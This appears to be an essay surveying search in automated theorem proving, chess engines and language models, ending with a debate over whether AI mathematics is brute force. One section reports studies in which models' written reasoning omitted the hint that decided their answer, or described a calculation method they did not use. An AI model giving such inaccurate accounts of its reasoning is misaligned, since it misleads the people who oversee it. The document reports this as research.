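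Participants trained a much smaller network on implications between laws, each labelled true or false, and it correctly predicted 99.7% of those it had not seen. When trained on only 0.1% of the implications, it was still right 92.2% of the time, compared with about 63% for always answering "false". The network produces no proofs, and an error rate of 0.3% would mean about 66,000 mistakes over the whole list, far more than the number of hard cases. It would be most useful for deciding whether a program should look for a proof or a counterexample first.

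Tao and Damek Davis later based a contest on the project. The first aim, Tao explained in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, was to compress the 22 million results into a short "cheat sheet" that people could read. In the first stage, language models had to answer yes or no. The second stage also requires a proof or counterexample that Lean accepts for every answer, according to the SAIR Foundation's page for that stage, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*.

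Successful entries in the second stage relied heavily on classical search. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a Python program that alternates between looking for proofs and counterexamples, starting with the methods that need the least computation. The program solved 199 of 200 problems in the official evaluation, tying for sixth place, and took less than 48 minutes in total, or about 14 seconds per problem. It could call a language model as a last resort, but the public results don't fully record whether it did.

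In *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication*, Ma, Zhang and Cázares (2026) report that their solver produced accepted answers for all 1,889 public problems without calling a language model. They stress that these were known problems and that the result doesn't show how the solver would perform on hidden ones. In one case, their program searched for 120 seconds without finding a counterexample with eight elements. It found one in 0.3 seconds after they made it use the fact that no row or column of the counterexample's table could repeat an element.

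The contest doesn't show how today's strongest models would do, because its organisers gave the solvers modest language models. Kissas's result comes from a leaderboard for GPT-OSS-120B, which is far behind the current leaders. The contest does show that nearly all of these questions can be answered without a language model, which is unsurprising because Prover9 proves most of the true ones in a second or less.

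### Chess

A chess program must choose a move before its time runs out, and usually nobody can check whether the move was the best one. But two programs can play each other with equal time, so chess is a good test of different ways to use that time.

Traditional engines look several moves ahead and score the final positions. They save work with *alpha-beta pruning*: once an engine finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already found, it skips the other replies to that move. The saving depends on how well the engine guesses which moves to examine first. With 35 legal moves per position, there are about 2.3 trillion sequences of eight moves. If the engine always examines the best move first, it can reach the same decision after scoring only about 3 million final positions, several hundred thousand times fewer than without pruning.

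AlphaZero used a guide that took much more computation. It learned chess by playing against itself, and a large neural network supplied the policy and value for its tree search. In results DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games of a 1,000-game match, lost six and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

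The two programs had equal time in the main match but different hardware. AlphaZero ran its network on four of Google's AI chips, which Stockfish couldn't have used. Counting positions also understates AlphaZero's work, since its network did far more calculation for each position than Stockfish's handwritten scoring formula. The match showed that a learned evaluation could make up for searching positions a thousand times more slowly than the Stockfish of that time.

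A network can also play chess without any explicit search. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained one with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each legal move. The network plays the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. But in its developers' own tournament, Stockfish with a twentieth of a second per move was still rated about 400 points higher, which means it would be expected to score about 91% of the points against the network.

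This system still depended on search, which was done beforehand to produce its training data. Stockfish had evaluated about 15 billion moves for it, at a twentieth of a second each, which adds up to about 24 years on one processor. This doesn't settle whether such a network also looks ahead internally.

Search still greatly improves a network that can already play. In the same tournament, AlphaZero's network was roughly 900 points stronger with 400 steps of tree search per move than when it just played its most probable move.

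Stockfish itself switched to a small neural network designed for speed in 2020. A chess move changes the position of only one or two pieces and sometimes removes another, so the engine can update the network's first layer, which is by far the largest, instead of recalculating it. Yu Nasu had invented this design for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. With the network, Stockfish typically examined about 60% as many positions per second as before, but it became much stronger. In 2024 its developers removed the handwritten evaluation altogether.

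Modern Stockfish thus combines AlphaZero's main advantage with most of its own former speed. Its small network runs millions of times per second and was trained partly on data from the larger, slower network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero.

### The price of a better guess

A guide that makes each candidate ten times as likely to succeed is worth using if it slows the program by less than a factor of ten. This explains why random points with a fast engine could match a trained model with a slow one, and why Stockfish gained from a network that reduced its speed by 40%.

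As with repeated sampling, more computation often helps little once the easy problems are solved, and choosing better candidates usually helps more than using a faster computer. AlphaGeometry solved 25 problems instead of 21 when it kept 64 times as many sets of points. In the algebra project, a complete search of small tables settled nearly all the false implications, but searching all tables of the next size was infeasible.

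Knowledge is often most useful inside the fast part of the program. HAGeo's coincidences, the formula ax + by and Stockfish's small network all take little computation, so the program can apply them to every candidate. A large language model takes far more, so each run has to save far more work. It can do that where one good suggestion makes many deductions possible, as a new point does in geometry, but a prover would finish the typical algebraic implication before the model had written its first sentence.

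Neither speed nor guidance helps if the search space contains no solution. AlphaGeometry2 could not attempt six of the 50 olympiad problems because its language couldn't express them. Someone then has to change what the program searches, as participants in the algebra project did when they constructed infinite counterexamples by hand.

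## Does a language model search within its own reasoning?

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry use language models inside a search that other software controls, so anyone with the code can see what the search covers. Repeated sampling also happens outside the model. When a model writes one long answer by itself, a search could happen in only two places. One is the text, where the model can propose an idea, reject it and try another. The other is the *activations*, the numbers a network computes between its input and its next token.

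A language model computes in a fixed number of layers, each working on the activations from the layer before, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token. Writing out its reasoning lets it do more calculation in total, because each new token brings another pass through the layers, and the model can use the earlier text as notes.

### Backtracking in the text

In the number game Countdown, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 9 and the target is 24. A model might write that 9 + 7 + 5 + 2 is only 23, that 9 × 2 + 7 − 5 is only 20, and that 7 × 5 is 35, which is 11 too many. The remaining numbers, 9 and 2, add up to 11, so 7 × 5 − 9 − 2 gives 24.

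*Critique-GRPO* (2025) defines several of the behaviours in this example. *Verification* means checking intermediate results, as when the model compares 23 with 24. *Backtracking* means recognising an error or dead end and explicitly changing the approach. *Backward chaining* means reasoning from the desired result to the steps it requires, as when the model looks for a way to remove 11.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) connects behaviours such as verifying and backtracking to gains from reinforcement learning. It compares a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on Countdown. After the same training, the Qwen model solved about 60% of the problems and the Llama model about 30%. The Qwen model already tended to verify and backtrack before training. A little fine-tuning on examples of these behaviours let the Llama model catch up, even when the examples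 ended in wrong answers. This is good evidence that the behaviours helped cause the gains.

Countdown is very easy to search, though. There are at most 3,888 ways to combine four numbers one pair at a time, and a simple program could test them all almost instantly. Checking whether a result equals the target is also easy. In a long proof, a model may not be able to tell that it has reached a dead end, so a habit of backtracking could help much less.

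Counting the behaviours is harder than defining them. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to label the behaviours in 480 answers from a model already trained to reason, 16 for each problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Backtracking appeared in every answer, so its presence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper therefore tracks each behaviour's share of the total count, but backtracking's share can rise just because another behaviour became rarer. *Critique-GRPO* counts each behaviour at most once per answer, so an answer that changes approach once is counted the same as one that does so fifty times.

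None of these counts measures coverage. A backtracking program records the options it still has to try, but a model has only its text, and it may overlook an option or try the same one twice. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) found invalid steps and redundant exploration in the written reasoning of several leading models. They argue that such models can look competent on simple tasks but get much worse as the tasks become more complex.

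### Look-ahead in a chess network

A chess network that plays without outside search might rely on familiar patterns, or it might look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on the policy network of Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network is a 15-layer transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the activations for one square at a time.

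In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. For each one, they altered the position slightly so that the network preferred another move. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered position.

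In layer 10, replacing the square where White's second move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential square in each puzzle had a much smaller effect on average, equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a route this information takes. Transformers use numbers called attention weights to control how much information passes from one square to another. One component of the network has 4,096 of them, including one for information passing from the second landing square to the first. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting that weight alone to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

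Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts a particular fact from the activations. It identified the landing square of the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

These experiments show that the network uses information about a future move in difficult positions, but not that it compares several lines of play, as a search would. The researchers also chose puzzles with a single best line that the network had found. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines. How far it looked ahead varied greatly between positions.

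Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer ranked first. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final layer did not. The signs of look-ahead remained, but the later layers shifted the output towards safer moves. Of these puzzles, 87% required a sacrifice.

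Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a network failed to find the right one. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed on 129 that it had previously solved. Leela's outside search, given enough time, also recovered the lost solutions.

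### Plans in a Sokoban network

The evidence for internal search is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning matters because the player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. The network had no built-in search procedure or explicit model of the game. It runs its three layers three times before each move.

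Bush and colleagues' probes predict, for each square, whether the player will later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions form a map of the network's plan. The maps grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several routes developing at once. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five steps, the extra computation made the maps more accurate.

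They also changed the plans directly in 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route. They added activations that meant "never step here" along the short route and activations for the right direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the player then solved 90% to 99% of the levels by the long route, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of similar strength. The corresponding change to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of another 200 levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

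This resembles search more closely than the chess results do, because the network develops alternative routes and revises them. But it can keep working on the same plan from one step to the next, whereas Leela's network passes through its layers once per position. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network. It is still unknown whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a less restricted environment.

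### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models are harder to study because a sentence can continue in many ways. Rhyming poems are easier to study because the rhyme limits how a line can end. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activations for "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activations, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also added activations for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

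Predicting a later word from a model's activations isn't enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes activations that only reveal the coming rhyme from those that change it when researchers replace them. Hanna and Ameisen also require the plan to shape the words leading up to the rhyme.

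In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with two different rhyme sounds, and added it at a single token near the end of a new first line. In one example, the next line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The middle of the line changed as well as the last word. They concluded that this kind of planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights.

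Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion from five Qwen-3 models. Changing the activations for the rhyme sound made the largest model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without interference. But when they removed the last word, the altered lines were no more likely than the original ones to lead to the new rhyme. The models seemed to write most of the second line without much of a plan. Near its end, they retrieved the sound from the first line.

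Jacopin (*Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026) tried to reproduce the Anthropic result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, while 4 had the new rhyme without any replacement. Jacopin thinks this limits where the original finding applies but does not refute it.

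These results may be compatible. If small models store the rhyme sound at the last word of the first line and retrieve it later, a change at that word would affect the rhyme but a change at the line break would not. Maar and colleagues could steer at either place, whereas Jacopin replaced only the line break in this test. The results still conflict on whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme. Even in Haiku, the evidence concerns a few candidate words less than a line ahead, which is far from comparing thousands of possible proofs.

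### Small transformers and growing graphs

Researchers can test search more directly with graphs, since they can generate unlimited examples with known answers. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) gave small transformers a start point, a goal and a list of one-way connections between points. Each model had to name the next point on a path to the goal. This is equivalent to a simple kind of proof search, in which each point is a statement and each connection is a rule such as "if Alice is a mammal, then Alice is warm-blooded".

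Performance depended heavily on the training examples. Ordinary random graphs usually need only one or two steps of look-ahead, and a network trained on them failed when it needed more. The researchers then made graphs that needed different amounts of look-ahead equally often and offered no easy shortcuts. After training on 883 million of these, a six-layer network was nearly perfect on graphs with up to 41 points.

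The network worked on every point at once, storing for each a set of other points that could be reached from it. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance covered could double from one layer to the next. Unlike propose-and-backtrack search, this method can in principle account for every path without following any path individually.

Among eight-layer networks given a fixed amount of training, the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Making the networks larger didn't reliably help, even on graphs with 31 points. The researchers also trained networks to write out a depth-first search, which follows one path until it ends and then backtracks. Three layers were enough for this, but larger graphs again made training harder.

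Different training data might remove part of this difficulty. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide which points in a graph are connected if no shortest path is longer than 3^L steps, which is 27 steps for three layers. Training on graphs within this limit led the network towards an exact method, while graphs beyond it encouraged a shortcut based on how many connections each point has. Standard transformers also learned the exact method when the researchers left out the graphs beyond the limit.

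The type of graph also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers reached near-perfect accuracy on grids but generalised poorly to graphs made of separate chains.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* suggests that future transformers won't solve this task with standard training. That claim extrapolates far from experiments on tiny networks, and the results of Ye and colleagues are a reason to doubt it. The successes don't carry over easily to theorem proving either, because these networks received the whole graph as input, whereas a prover has to generate the graph while searching it.

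### Removing the familiar names

A model that produces a correct proof may also have remembered a similar one. One way to test this is with the Natural Number Game, a popular tutorial in which beginners use Lean to prove basic facts, such as a + b = b + a, from a few axioms. According to *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (2025), it is a rite of passage for many Lean users, so language models' training data probably includes many of its proofs.

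*Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) introduced the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, built from 68 of these problems. The game replaces the names of definitions, operators, axioms and theorems with increasingly random strings but leaves the logic unchanged. For example, `add_comm` might first become `adq_comm` and later `x7Rk`. The game has six levels, from the original names to completely random ones. Li gave each model the renamed definitions, the earlier theorems and a list of basic tactics, and Lean checked its proofs. Five models each made five attempts at every problem on every level, for a total of 10,200 attempts.

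When the names were obscured, accuracy fell significantly for the two general-purpose models, GPT-4o (p = 0.024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the names had no effect. The changes in accuracy were not statistically significant for the three reasoning models, GPT-5 (p = 0.09), DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.16) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31). All five models took significantly longer with obscured names. Partly changed names sometimes hurt accuracy more than completely random ones, perhaps because the remaining letters were misleading.

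The tests are too weak to support Li's conclusion that the reasoning models kept the same accuracy. With only five runs per level, a modest drop could easily go unnoticed, and GPT-5's result is close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The models may have taken longer because they had to search more intensively, as Li suggests, but random strings usually take up more tokens than familiar words, so they would be slower to process in any case.

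The results are evidence against the idea that the reasoning models merely matched names to remembered proofs, but they don't rule out more abstract recall. The renamed game still has the structure of ordinary arithmetic, and a model may recognise that structure or remember that induction usually works in such problems. Li acknowledges this possibility but reports that no model tried to translate the new names back or mentioned the standard axioms.

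Newer tests separate these cues more carefully. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) renames only the variables and hypotheses in Lean theorems, so every library reference remains as a clue. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) disguises the rules of 86 games with placeholder terms, dictionary words or random strings. Random strings only remove clues, but dictionary words can also mislead a model because their usual meanings don't fit the game.

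Such a test works only if the new names are consistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) contrasts two ways of disguising a program. One gives each variable a single new name throughout, which preserves the logic. The other picks a new name at random each time the variable appears, which destroys the links between its uses. If accuracy drops after random renaming, the cause could simply be that the program no longer contains the information the model needs.

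### When the text leaves out the cause

Li's observation that no model mentioned the standard axioms is weak evidence, because written reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models pushed towards a wrong answer often wrote explanations justifying it. Maar and colleagues treat this as a form of planning, since the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the argument.

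*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured the problem in newer models. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning could look like a careful comparison of the options even though the hint had decided the answer.

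A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it performed, even in simple arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1.

A gap like this limits what anyone can learn about a model's search from its text, though it doesn't make a Lean proof less reliable. For example, OpenAI's summary of the reasoning behind the unit distance proof may show which ideas the model wrote down and rejected, but it can't show how many others the network represented in its activations, or why one idea came first.

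## Is what AI systems do when they solve problems brute force?

In 2024 Dean and Naibo argued that finding proofs is inherently difficult for any computer and that the well-known successes of automated methods were all brute force. They therefore predicted that famous open problems would probably stay out of reach for a long time. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems Dean and Naibo had listed. The prediction was wrong, but the mathematics behind it still holds, so the mistake must lie in the reasoning that led from the mathematics to the prediction.

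### Three premises

The argument updates the one that Lighthill and Rabin made in the 1970s:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and complexity theory accurately measures how difficult it is.
2. By that measure, it is extremely difficult.
3. No computer that people can build and use will solve arbitrary instances of such a difficult problem.

Dean and Naibo conclude that AI "will not lead to a substantial reduction in the difficulty" of this central goal.

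The first premise replaces the question "Is this conjecture true?" with "Does this conjecture follow from the axioms?", which complexity theory can classify. One objection is that mathematicians look for informal arguments, which are easier to find than complete formal proofs. Dean and Naibo reply that finding the idea is usually the hard part, and turning a finished argument into a formal proof is mostly routine by comparison.

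They base the second premise on classical results about undecidable and intractable problems, and add that deciding provability is as hard as a semi-decidable problem can be. A program that could decide whether any statement is provable could also decide whether any computer program will ever stop, which is impossible.

The third premise must also cover future hardware. Complexity theorists call a machine "reasonable" if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can simulate it with only a polynomial slowdown. Today's computers all qualify. A machine whose processors could create more processors at every step, without limit, would not qualify and could overcome the combinatorial explosion, but physics seems to rule it out. The chips that run neural networks do many calculations in parallel, but only up to a fixed number, so they don't change how the work grows with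 the size of the problem.

The weakness of this argument is that it concerns "arbitrary" questions, and the questions mathematicians ask may be easier than the worst case. Dean and Naibo recognized this and wrote that it would be "highly germane" if automated methods had already settled a longstanding open question. They examined three results that might seem to come close.

### Four marks of brute force

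The three results are McCune's proof about Robbins algebras, the SAT solution of the Pythagorean triples problem and FunSearch's cap set. Dean and Naibo count all three as brute force because they share four marks:

- The program generates candidates and tests them.
- The method is general-purpose and doesn't use the mathematical content of the problem.
- The search takes more steps than a person could survey.
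- A finite object, called a *witness*, is enough to settle the statement.

The fourth mark is the logical form of the statement. "Dimension 8 contains a cap set of 512 points" is an existence claim, so one example proves it. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so checking numbers one by one could refute it by finding a counterexample but could never prove it.

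The Riemann hypothesis is of the second kind, though its usual statement hides this. Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent version that needs only arithmetic. For a whole number n, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most

H + e^H × ln H

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the formula gives about 28.3, so the inequality narrowly holds. A program could check one n after another forever without proving that it holds for every n.

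Dean and Naibo thought such problems call for other methods, such as analogies, concepts from apparently unrelated fields and new abstract theories. They didn't rule out that brute force might one day settle a famous problem, but thought this "may still be a long way off". They expected AI's influence on mathematics to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

### A proof is also a witness

A program can't prove the Riemann hypothesis by checking every whole number, but it can search through possible proofs. Finding one proof, which is a finite object, would show that the hypothesis is provable, and the same is true of every theorem. Euclid's theorem that there is always a larger prime has a more complicated logical form than the Riemann hypothesis, yet its proof takes a few lines. A statement's logical form determines whether a search through examples can settle it, but we can tell very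 little from it about how hard a proof is to find.

Dean and Naibo concede this in their conclusion but give two reasons for thinking it matters little. The first is that some philosophers deny that mathematical truth is the same as provability. The second is that automated provers would face considerable challenges with statements more complex than those in the three examples. The first would matter if the hypothesis were true but had no proof, because the search would then never end. The second may have been a fair judgement of the technology of 2024, but it no longer follows from logical form.

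Another difficulty is that Dean and Naibo count the Robbins problem as one that a witness settles, because McCune's program looked for a derivation. The original question was whether *all* Robbins algebras are Boolean, which is also a universal statement. By the same reasoning, the Riemann hypothesis is a question that a witness settles too.

The one real difference between the two problems is that logic guarantees a derivation exists if all Robbins algebras are Boolean, whereas the Riemann hypothesis might have been true without following from the usual axioms. That possibility was a reason to doubt that anyone would ever find a proof, but not to expect machines to do worse than people, who also need a proof.

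### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many there are below any limit. According to the hypothesis Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of the limit. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than about 1.1 million.

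Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Alpöge's account. The work took about six weeks, from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

The proof was modeled on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about function fields, a parallel number system built from polynomials. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding hypothesis for function fields decades earlier. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of a certain kind. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting a double root twice, a triple root three times and so on. If such a polynomial has a triple root at every point of interest, there can be at most 33 of these points, and the limit would be lower if each root repeated more often.

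Repeated roots are hard to imitate with whole numbers, because mathematicians usually detect them by differentiating, and whole numbers can't be differentiated in the ordinary sense. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards a similar setting for the real problem. There he and Claude used *theta lifts*, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift in a chain takes the place of one repetition. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X. Alpöge chose this suggestion as the one most likely to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

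The two also had recent results to build on. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI's October release included a proof of the generalized quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The release also included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros, which would be exceptions to the full hypothesis, don't exist.

A list of the ideas that worked doesn't show how many failed. More is known about an earlier search, in which an unreleased version of Claude found a new result on a related problem in August 2026. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the search involved 60 subagents, 650 failed ideas and little human guidance. Anthropic says some subagents looked for counterexamples, some searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result, and some proved it again from scratch. The number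 theorist James Maynard saw no route from these methods to the full hypothesis. He may have been right, since the timeline of the November proof starts with OpenAI's October result.

Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a full check in which every file compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and statements that the theorems depend on. The day after the announcement, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

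The formal proof was therefore complete before anyone had written a full version for human readers. Dean and Naibo had assumed that someone finds an informal argument first and others formalise it later.

### Do the four marks fit?

Claude and Alpöge generated ideas and tested them, but mathematicians who work without AI do this too. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) describes ordinary research as many hours spent on examples and on "guessing at lemmas and trying to prove them". If that counts as generate-and-test, the first mark fits nearly all mathematical research, so it can't show what is special about machines.

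The second mark of brute force partly applies. Anderson, writing about open problems in general, jokes that a link to the problem and a few words of encouragement are enough of a prompt. The same model writes software and answers medical questions. Dean and Naibo make the stronger point that, in the Robbins search, nothing about Boolean algebra influenced which equation the program tried next. They also doubt that the model in FunSearch had "understood" anything about cap sets, partly because its training data was apparently unrelated to them.

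Neither point applies to the Riemann proof. A suggestion about the length of a chain of theta lifts is useful only in this part of mathematics, and current language models are trained on a great deal of number theory. A general learning method can produce very specialised steps, as it does in people.

The third mark is about the length of the search, not the length of the proof. The 17 million lines belong to the finished proof, so they aren't evidence that the search was too long for a person to survey. For the August search, a person could have read a list of the 650 failed ideas, though probably not everything the subagents wrote about them. No one could read the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced on the Navier–Stokes problem. The mark therefore fits some AI results much better than others.

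The fourth mark fits only in the sense in which it fits every theorem with a proof.

The Riemann proof also fits Dean and Naibo's description of the opposite of brute force. It uses an analogy to transfer an argument from function fields to whole numbers, and combines this with ideas from Fourier analysis and theta lifts. A proof can fit both descriptions because "generate and test" describes a procedure and "analogy" describes what the procedure generates. Dean and Naibo seem to have assumed that a generate-and-test program would not produce analogies. None of the complexity theorems supports this assumption, and it led to their mistaken forecast.

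### What the theorems still rule out

Dean and Naibo could reply that their basic argument was about all of mathematics, and that one proof doesn't affect it. The worst-case theorems still stand, and the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than it looked. They could add that the system as a whole still generates many candidates and tests them with a general method, so it is still brute force in their sense.

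All of this is correct, but the theorems don't support the forecast that people will keep solving famous problems while machines fail. Dean and Naibo themselves say that the task is hard for computers "for essentially the same reason it is difficult for humans".

There is also good evidence that AI will make proofs substantially easier to find for the problems that mathematicians care about. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Frequent mention is only a rough measure of importance, but AI companies didn't choose the list.

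Selection was a serious concern with earlier results, because the problems might have become famous only after AI solved them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it for decades as a warning sign of very capable AI. This doesn't establish how often AI succeeds, but it makes that kind of selection unlikely here.

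Many people without any theory of brute force also underestimated how fast the systems were improving. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis to be resolved in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected it around 2035. Mowshowitz also reproduces an estimate by Claude, which gave a 0.05% probability of a resolution within a 40-day period. Dean and Naibo made the error harder to notice by giving what looked like a reason of principle.

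Dean and Naibo class the statement that P and NP differ as logically more complex than the Riemann hypothesis, so by their reasoning it should be even less accessible to brute force. After the Riemann proof, the odds on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction. If an AI system did prove that P and NP differ, the theorem would support Dean and Naibo's third premise, because it would establish that SAT has no polynomial-time method, but the way it was found would contradict their forecast again.

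### 10^1975 subsets and 2.5 million trials

Testing every set of points in dimension 8 would take more than 10^1975 tests, while FunSearch found its record after about 2.5 million. Both methods are brute force in Dean and Naibo's sense. That label may be accurate, but it can't explain why FunSearch succeeded, because it also applies to exhaustive testing, which would never have finished. To explain FunSearch's success, we need to know what made its candidates so much better than arbitrary sets.

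FunSearch's success is partly the work of the people who decided to search for short priority functions. Dean and Naibo also mention comparisons that are relevant to the rest. FunSearch found *admissible sets*, smaller objects from which one can build large cap sets in high dimensions. Its developers could not find the same sets with a SAT solver, a genetic algorithm that made random changes, or a different language model.

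The genetic algorithm is the most interesting of these because it failed even though it shares the first two marks with FunSearch. Dean and Naibo point out that the developers didn't explore the full range of settings, so these comparisons are weak. But they are the right kind of experiment, because they keep the generate-and-test cycle and change where the candidates come from.

The developers suspect that FunSearch works because it favours short programs. Dean and Naibo object that an exhaustive search through every subset also has a very short program, so shortness can't be the whole reason. They are right, but FunSearch also discards programs that take too long, and the exhaustive search would be among the first discarded. Favouring programs that are both short and fast leaves far fewer useless ones.

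Dean and Naibo end by asking whether such successes have an explanation or are just "good luck". Luck played some part, since most FunSearch runs missed the record, but it can't account for a difference of more than 1,960 orders of magnitude.

### Brute intelligence

The July 2026 essay *Brute intelligence* keeps the word "brute" but applies it to the number of attempts, each of which is intelligent. It contrasts a million monkeys at typewriters with a million scientists in a million labs, all working on the same question.

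The occasion was the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge had just disproved with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then always undo the first.

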